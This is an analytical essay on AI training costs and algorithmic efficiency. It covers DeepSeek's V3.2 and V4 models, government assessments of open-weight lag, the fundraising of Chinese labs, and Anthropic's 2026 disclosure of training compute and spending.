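All these calculations assume that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which the benefit grows with scale. A mixture-of-experts design might cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A small lab that adopted the design would then save little compute, while its larger rivals would save most of theirs.

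The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose first author is also Gundlach. Its experiments showed that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grows with compute. A revised version extends the calculation to the typical compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, algorithms had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period was only about twentyfold, or 1.3-fold a year, slower than hardware improved.

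Two changes account for 88% of the large-scale gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. In 2022, developers corrected how they divided compute between model size and training text, which contributed another factor of 3.7. Everything else the researchers counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts into a rate of about 9% a year.

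This complicates the argument that small budgets catch up, because Gundlach's earlier paper assumed that the $1,000 developer got the full 2.8-fold gain every year, and the later one suggests that developers with budgets that small got much less. Fogelson and colleagues reply that scale-dependent gains have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's investment. Scores with a ceiling would still converge, but a small lab would take longer to catch up.

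It also makes past rates a poor guide to the future. Every lab already uses transformers, so no one can gain again by switching to them. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but only a one-time factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers. If a lab stopped increasing its compute, much of the "algorithmic progress" it had counted on could stop as well.

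The experiments behind these figures were very small. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also do not cover reasoning models or test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the recent progress.

A real small-scale example gives a rate in between. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, built a small language model called nanochat, which costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. He estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. At the 3.92-fold yearly rate in Gundlach's fixed-budget model, it would have fallen to about $3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical essay from February 2026, suggests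 a rough breakdown of the 600-fold fall: sixfold from hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the chips, and eightfold from better data. Its author guesses that core algorithms, apart from the transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018.

A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points to a larger gain that did not come from distillation or AI-written data. Gopher, a model from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed to reach the same score on a test of common sense, and its paper described almost no new algorithms that could explain the difference. If data was the reason, a small lab could benefit just as a large one does, but only if the developer shares the data or says how it was chosen.

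Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the methods that all developers share from those that seem particular to one company. Over the period they studied, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.5, while companies at a given time could differ by as much as 61-fold. At the frontier, both mattered less than compute itself, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. Better methods made the most difference to models below the frontier.

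These findings give a talented small lab some hope, since good private methods can make up for a large difference in budget, as DeepSeek's did for a while. But a less talented one can't count on getting the leaders' improvements for free. A small lab will also have trouble finding new methods that help only at scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Other ideas can look bad in small experiments and work well in large ones, and a lab that can afford only small experiments would discard them.

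Scale-dependence may partly reflect what researchers have looked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field found algorithms suited to enormous training runs because the leading labs were planning such runs. If compute stayed limited, researchers might instead find methods that get more and more out of small runs, as some academic labs already do. A lab with a fixed budget has good reason to look for such methods.

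## 2026: the cheaper labs stay close and raise billions

DeepSeek comes closer than any other lab to a test of these theories. It matched the public frontier in reasoning in January 2025 with funding from one hedge fund, and it took no outside investment until June 2026. The models it released in between show how well an efficient lab could keep up on that funding alone.

### DeepSeek's own explanation for falling behind

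DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, a year after V3. In the accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek begins by conceding that closed models had recently been improving much faster than open-weight ones and that the gap "appears to be widening". It attributes the gap to attention that is slow on long texts, too little compute in post-training, and agents that handle unfamiliar tasks badly. In the conclusion, DeepSeek says V3.2's weaker world knowledge comes from "fewer total training FLOPs" and that it plans to scale up pretraining.

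DeepSeek built V3.2 from an existing model, V3.1, instead of pretraining a new one. It trained V3.1 on another 946 billion tokens, about 6% as many as it had used for V3. This taught the model a form of attention that needs less compute, in which each token attends to 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. Post-training then cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, compared with about 5.5% for R1 and 0.2% for V3. Much of this post-training had the model use tools in about 1,800 simulated environments.

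The results were uneven. On reasoning benchmarks, V3.2 was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. A variant called Speciale, which DeepSeek trained only on reasoning, matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek kept up where a moderate amount of reinforcement learning (RL) helps a lot, and fell behind on factual knowledge, which a model acquires mostly in pretraining. A shortage of compute is a more flattering explanation for DeepSeek than a shortage of ideas, but it fits this pattern.

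### V4: three times the compute

DeepSeek did scale up. In April 2026, it released preview versions of V4 in two sizes, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate their pretraining compute with the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D. For the larger model, V4-Pro, this gives

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
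| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Estimated pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Cost at V3's rate | $5.3 million | about $4 million | about $16 million |

V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, but only a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B. The $16 million is a rough guess based on the speed and rental price of V3's chips, and it leaves out attention and post-training.

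Some websites give a much lower training cost. FoxxeLabs' *DeepSeek V4's $5.2M Training Cost Disrupts US AI Dominance* puts it at an estimated $5.2 million and says V4 has one trillion parameters, which is wrong for both versions. The $5.2 million figure has no known primary source and looks too low for V4-Pro. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would buy 2.6 million hours, so each chip would have had to run three times as fast as those used for V3. Newer chips might be that fast, but they also cost more to rent. The figure is suspiciously close to the $5.3 million that DeepSeek reported for pretraining V3.

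DeepSeek also made post-training more elaborate. It trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using worked examples and then RL for each. It then distilled the specialists into a single model, which writes its own answers and is trained to move its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. Because each specialist needs its own round of RL, the cost of a single pretraining run covers even less of the work than it did for V3.

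V4-Flash supports the claim that reaching a past frontier level takes little capital. Before post-training, it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, although its pretraining used only about three quarters as much compute as V3's.

### Two estimates of V4's lag

DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, suggesting it trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". V4-Pro also trailed Gemini on knowledge, but beat it on academic tests with very long inputs. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4-Pro came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the lag felt longer than DeepSeek admitted.

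The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, measured a longer gap. It found in May that V4-Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's published scores put it level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only two months old.

CAISI treats models as students taking the same exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

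p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when an American model first reached the new model's ability. On its scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

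The individual scores show where the lag comes from:

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
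| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

V4-Pro is close to Opus 4.6 on the last four benchmarks and far behind on the first three. The questions for PortBench and for this version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, so developers could hardly have trained on them. Public benchmarks probably overstate V4-Pro's ability, either because DeepSeek tuned the model for them or because the questions leaked into its training text.

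But CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, two of which have only one benchmark, so the three benchmarks on which V4-Pro did worst make up half of the overall result. A buyer who cares mostly about science and mathematics would find a shorter lag. CAISI is also part of a government that competes with China over AI, though it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond.

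V4 did not have R1's effect on markets. The Council on Foreign Relations described the reaction as muted and saw no evidence that Chinese companies were closing the gap. V4-Pro was still much cheaper to use than its rivals. Fortune (2026) reported a price of $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

By the summer, another Chinese lab had overtaken DeepSeek. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website that users see. In a broader ranking of text models, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

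A week later, though, the British and American government institutes tested K3 on hacking and found it well behind the best American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest models did so six or seven times.

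The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the results include abilities that are blocked for ordinary customers. This is the right comparison for judging whether a cheaper lab has matched the frontier, but it exaggerates the difference those customers would see.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and released its weights on November 4. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class that can handle a million tokens of input. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Moonshot made it by giving K3 further post-training, and it scored above GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model from the larger OpenAI, on an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It did not score above every closed model.

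### Counting the months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, the machine-learning writer looked up its score and then went back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as much. In symbols, the lag on day t is

lag(t) = t − min{u : F(u) ≥ s(t)}

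where s(t) is the best open-weight score on day t and F(u) is the best closed score on day u. On December 3, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo led the American ones with 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

Measuring the lag on release day makes followers look closer than they usually are, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. K3 had been 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If no better open-weight model had appeared in the 100 days between them, the lag would have risen to 195 days before falling to 64, and would have averaged 145 days over that period.

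However, measuring to the date the weights were released slightly overstates how far behind a cheaper lab is in what it can build. Customers could use K3.1 Pro twelve days before anyone could download it, so Moonshot's own lag at launch was 52 days.

Averaged over longer periods, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of 4.4 months using METR's data on task length, the measure on which a fixed budget in theory falls ever further behind. In Mozilla's data, the task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so at any date they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as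 open-weight models can. If the best closed model has an even chance of completing a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model has an even chance of completing one of about 7 hours.

Mozilla also finds that task length doubles faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla promotes open-source software, and trends fitted to so few models can easily change, but this finding is evidence against the widening gap that DeepSeek described. It doesn't contradict the theory about fixed budgets, because the developers of these models have been raising their budgets.

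Open-weight models trail closed ones by longer in hacking than in most other areas. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

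| What was measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Progress index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Combined benchmarks, average for 2026 (Epoch AI) | best at each date | 4 months |
| Task length (Mozilla) | trend for open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
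| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Five domains, partly private tests, May 2026 (CAISI) | V4-Pro | 8 months |

Private tests generally show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models trail by eight to ten months on benchmarks with secret questions and four to six months on public ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release, which fits the idea that R1 came out when catching up was unusually easy.

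Any one narrow gap can also mislead, as earlier comparisons show. SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on the standard tests of each period. Mixtral, an open-weight model from December 2023, seemed to be closing in on GPT-4 until OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. By the time DeepSeek's V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's composite score, OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models.

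### The models nobody can test

All these figures compare released models, so they measure the distance to the public frontier. Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. After training a model, a lab still has to test it for safety and prepare to serve it to customers, and may choose not to release it.

The followers have unreleased models too, so what matters is the difference in how long each side waits:

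true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose that Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for three months before releasing it, while Moonshot had K3.1 Pro for two weeks. Measured from when each company had its model, Moonshot's lag would be 52 + 90 − 14 = 128 days, or about four months, instead of 52 days. These delays are hypothetical, because neither company publishes the real ones. But leaders probably do wait longer than followers, because a follower that sells its model as nearly as good as the best one has good reason to release it before the leader releases a better one.

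The correction also counts against the claim that a lab can match today's frontier, which includes unreleased models, with little capital. Even K3.1 Pro, the closest follower by Raschka's measure, trailed the public frontier by nearly two months at launch.

### How cheap is a lab that stays four months behind?

A short lag doesn't prove that the follower's budget was small. The theory of catching up gives a way to estimate it. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a lab that trails by t years can be getting by on a fraction

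s = r^(−t)

of the leader's training budget. With the Rosetta Stone estimate of sixfold savings in compute and hardware that improves 1.4-fold, r is 8.4. With the highest catch-up estimate, r is 84.

| Lag | Share of the leader's budget if r = 8.4 | Share if r = 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 33% |
| 4 months | 49% | 23% |
| 8 months | 24% | 5% |

By this arithmetic, a lab that stays four months behind spends a quarter to a half as much on training as the leader. A lab that spends much less but keeps up must have better methods than the leader's or a shortcut such as distillation, which American companies accuse both DeepSeek and Moonshot of using. None of these labs publishes its full training budget, so the formula can't be used to tell which explanation applies. The formula does suggest that staying this close year after year would require a budget that grows almost as fast as the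 leader's. In 2026 the Chinese labs began to raise money on that scale.

### June 2026: DeepSeek takes outside money

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June. Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, reported that it raised more than 50 billion yuan. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, or $59 billion.

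Liang himself was the largest investor, putting in about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) of his own money. According to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026), the internet company Tencent was considering investing about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Liang led the round, despite speculation that a large state fund for the chip industry would.

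Liang could take the money without giving up control because outsiders got only a small stake. Fifty billion yuan at a valuation of 400 billion buys 12.5% of the company. Liang's own contribution accounted for 5 points of that, which left outsiders with about 7.5% if everyone paid the same price per share. According to Jiang, Liang told the investors at an online meeting that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

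DeepSeek may have decided to raise money partly to keep its staff. In April, the trade paper DIGITIMES, for which Li writes, had linked the company's change of funding strategy to the loss of talented employees. When a company has never sold shares, its employees' shares have no market price, while rivals with listed stock can offer them shares they can sell.

### October 2026: twice as much again

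Four months later, DeepSeek raised about twice as much. Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported that it had increased its target twice to try to keep up with the leading Western companies. DeepSeek has not announced the amount. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites earlier reports that the target rose from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion, then to 105.5 billion ($15.7 billion).

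Company records support the final figure. They show that the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek after the round, which valued it at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). That makes their stake worth 106 billion yuan, very close to the reported sum.

Tencent affiliates and CATL-backed funds were again the largest outside investors, each contributing about 9.6% of the round. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-backed broker, each put in about 7.7%. China Telecom, also state-owned, put in less. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the investors as among China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

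The state's direct share is still small. China Mobile and the Citic entity together supplied about 15% of the round, which comes to 2.7% of DeepSeek. Other state investors would add to this, and the Chinese government can also influence a company without owning shares in it.

Liang probably kept control through this round as well. It diluted the first round's outside investors from 7.5% to about 6.2%, so with the new investors' 17.3%, outsiders would own a little under a quarter of DeepSeek. The new investors also hold their shares through a single partnership, so the company has one new shareholder on its books instead of dozens.

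Most of the money seems meant for computing. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that the round is intended to fund model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment, and cites earlier reports that DeepSeek was building a large data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. It also cites an industry analyst who believes DeepSeek is already training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters. The analyst expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion parameters next year, and some to have about 10 trillion.

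Even so, the final training run would take only a small part of the money. Pretraining a model with five times as many parameters as V4-Pro, both in total and in use for each token, on the same amount of text would cost about $80 million at V3's rate, or 0.5% of the October round. The rest could pay for experiments, RL, staff, serving customers and buildings that DeepSeek will use for many models. Together, the two rounds raised about $23 billion, which would run DeepSeek for 46 years at the $500 million a year that Interconnects estimated in early 2025, so Liang evidently plans to spend far more than that each year.

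### The other Chinese labs

DeepSeek raised outside money later than its Chinese rivals. When DeepSeek's first round closed in June, investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion, according to Jiang. MiniMax had already listed in Hong Kong and was worth $17.7 billion, while Zhipu, the maker of GLM, had a market value of $95 billion. In September, Zhipu, now called Z.AI, raised another $5 billion by selling shares and bonds, Global Times reported.

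By the end of 2026, each of these labs, including the developers of the strongest open-weight models, had taken money from investors. They raised far less than the leading American companies plan to spend, but none of them stays near the frontier on donations.

Money alone does not put a company ahead, either. Amazon is much larger than Moonshot and can spend far more, yet its Ergo model was three months behind Moonshot's open-weight model on Raschka's measure. Amazon may not have made Ergo a priority, but the gap still shows that skill and focus matter a lot.

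### Did DeepSeek need the money?

People who believe that frontier AI requires vast capital can cite 2026 as evidence. DeepSeek, which became famous for cheap training, blamed a lack of compute for its weaknesses, tripled its pretraining compute for V4, remained months behind the frontier, and then raised $23 billion to buy more compute. On this reading, R1 was a stroke of luck, and DeepSeek later reached the same conclusion as OpenAI and Anthropic.

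The other reading is that DeepSeek proved itself first and raised money because it could. It had built V3, R1, V3.2 and V4 without selling shares to outsiders. When it did sell, demand was so strong that it could double its target. In 2024, Liang had said that DeepSeek's problem was access to chips rather than money. ChinaTalk saw some signs in V4's design that Chinese hardware is becoming usable for this work. If so, money can now buy computing that it couldn't buy in 2024. DeepSeek may therefore have started raising money when money became more useful, rather than when it ran out of it.

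Investors' eagerness gave DeepSeek bargaining power, but it doesn't show whether the company needed their money. The $3 billion Liang put into the first round would have paid for six years at the early-2025 level of spending. DeepSeek could have survived without other investors and kept training models of V3's size, which get better each year as methods improve, but it needed them if it wanted to spend several billion dollars a year.

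It is harder to say whether staying at the frontier requires spending at that level, but DeepSeek's record suggests that one backer's money was not enough. Fifteen months after R1, the company's new flagship model was three to six months behind the frontier by DeepSeek's own account and eight months behind by CAISI's. Chip controls explain some of that gap, and an American lab with the same budget might have done better. But DeepSeek tried to keep up without outside investors for longer than any other lab has, and by the end it was still behind and looking for capital.

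DeepSeek has raised the money but does not yet behave much like a commercial company. It still gives its models away, and Liang told investors not to expect him to care about anything but better AI. That may be hard to keep up. Yicai Global writes that attention has turned to whether DeepSeek can deliver commercial results for its investors, and Gonzalez reports that analysts expect it to go public soon. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because further investment depends on revenue. V4-Pro is priced at about an eighth of what its American rivals charge, so it needs a great many customers to earn much.

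## Late 2026: where the leading labs' money goes

DeepSeek will probably spend only a small part of the $23 billion it raised in 2026 on final training runs. Anthropic spends far more but divides its money similarly. In October 2026 it published accounts showing computing costs in the billions of dollars, and in December it disclosed that most of that year's models had taken surprisingly little compute to train.

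### Less than 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the public frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. 10^26 FLOP is about 30 times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 and ten times what it used for V4-Pro, but less than three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

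Both men made this statement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes it to Kaplan, who published an article on how to measure AI progress, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes it to McCandlish, who posted on X. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, but he called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he also clarified that the count includes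 reinforcement learning.

Labs usually keep these numbers secret, but Anthropic had a policy reason to publish them. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for regulating frontier models, and since June Anthropic has wanted it lowered to 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the company was not arguing only for its own convenience.

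The disclosure covers most but not all released models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He also suspected that Anthropic had trained one of its Opus models partly by distilling Mythos. If so, that model's FLOP count would leave out the compute used to train Mythos, just as the count for a Chinese model distilled from Claude leaves out the compute used to train Claude.

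Anthropic also has stronger models that it has not released. 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while an internal model from November scored 186.3. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 (169.9) and Fable 5.1 (174.6). The disclosure therefore shows that some of the strongest released models were cheap to train, but not how much compute went into Anthropic's best model.

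### The price of one run

Anthropic has not said what these runs cost. V3 offers a way to estimate it, because DeepSeek published both the size of its run and the chip time it took. At V3's pretraining speed of 343 trillion operations per second per chip, 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 / (343 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 81 million GPU-hours

At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, one training run at the 10^26 limit would cost about $160 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's analysis *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The run would have cost less than 2% of that quarter's spending.

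Judged by the price of one final training run, as DeepSeek was in January 2025, Anthropic, the leading American lab, would also seem able to build a frontier model cheaply, for $160 million or less. But that run is a small part of what either lab spends. V3's run cost about 1% of the $500 million that Interconnects estimated for running DeepSeek for a year. A 10^26 FLOP run would cost about 0.4% of what Anthropic spends on computing alone in a year, at its third-quarter rate.

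The estimate assumes that Anthropic gets as much computing per dollar as DeepSeek did with V3. It may get more, because newer chips do more work per dollar. It may also get less if it trains with 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers, or if RL takes up much of the run, since generating text tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining does. The table shows how much these assumptions matter:

| Assumption | Cost of the run | Share of one quarter's spending |
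|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP at V3's speed and $2 an hour | $160 million | about 1.6% |
| Same run at $3 an hour | $240 million | about 2.4% |
| Same run at half the speed and $3 an hour | $490 million | about 4.9% |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP at V3's speed and $2 an hour | $490 million | about 4.9% |

The last row uses a figure Nesov suggested for Fable 5. Even at that figure, the run would take only about a twentieth of one quarter's spending.

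Anthropic trains several models a year, so the cost of a single run understates what it spends on final training. Ten models trained at the 10^26 limit in the first nine months of 2026 would have cost it $1.6 billion, or about 9% of the roughly $19 billion it spent on computing in that time. Chip counts, which require no assumption about rent, also suggest that final training uses a small share of the companies' computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. If each worked as fast as V3's chips, they could perform 10^26 operations in two days.

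The disclosure also counts against some earlier forecasts. In 2023, Dario Amodei thought the most expensive models might cost $10 billion to train in 2025, and the trend that Cottier and colleagues measured pointed to $1 billion by the start of 2027. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models probably cost much less than either figure. The company did need many billions of dollars, but it spent most of them on something other than those models' final training runs.

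Final runs may also become expensive again. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that this model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At V3's cost per FLOP, that would be $2.4 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's third-quarter spending.

### How the bills are growing

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, by You's estimates. These put the growth in spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI, which started from a higher level, has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, up from the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI's estimates imply for 2024. That is growth of about 2.7-fold a year.

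Anthropic's accounts suggest that a lab with no customers could not avoid most of this spending. The company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). More than $4.4 billion of that, over half, went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

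Serving customers had taken a larger share the year before. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's costs in 2025, and found that running models for customers made up about 40% of its computing bill. Epoch also broke down the costs of MiniMax and Zhipu, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
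|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42% of costs) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and other costs | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Research compute was the largest cost that Epoch could identify at all three companies. Zhipu spent nearly seven times its revenue on it, so serving customers was not its main expense. At its rate for the first half of 2025, Zhipu would have spent about $370 million a year on research compute, roughly an eleventh of what Anthropic spent.

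Serving customers costs money, but having customers also makes it possible to borrow. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips:

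1. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money and buys the chips.
2. Anthropic commits to leasing them for five years.
3. Its lease payments cover the interest and repay the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, $24 billion that Broadcom guarantees, and wanted 8.5% on a smaller part without the guarantee. Once the chips are in place, interest on the $24 billion alone will be about $1.4 billion a year, more than eight times the estimated price of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

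Neither Anthropic's shareholders nor its customers had to supply this money up front. Premise 3 of the capital-requirement argument, that only investors and customers can supply such sums, therefore looks too narrow if "investors" means people who buy shares. But the lenders expect Anthropic to repay them from future revenue. A charity with no revenue could hardly borrow on the same terms unless a rich donor guaranteed its payments.

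### What research compute is for

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they use their chips. Its category for improving capabilities includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and running AI internally to help with any of these. In the paper's made-up example of a lab's disclosure, this category takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes about a fifth. Another 7% is idle because the chips are spares, broken or newly arrived.

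Anthropic calls an idea that succeeds in experiments a "compute multiplier", because it lets the same amount of training compute produce a more capable model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a model's capability depends on its training compute times these multipliers. A lab with enough good multipliers can keep its final training run small, but it needs compute for the experiments that find them.

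RL takes research compute too, beyond the RL in the final run. Kaplan's charts, as 机器之心 describes them, show what a lab can gain from it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. OpenAI's models show a larger difference:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
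| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
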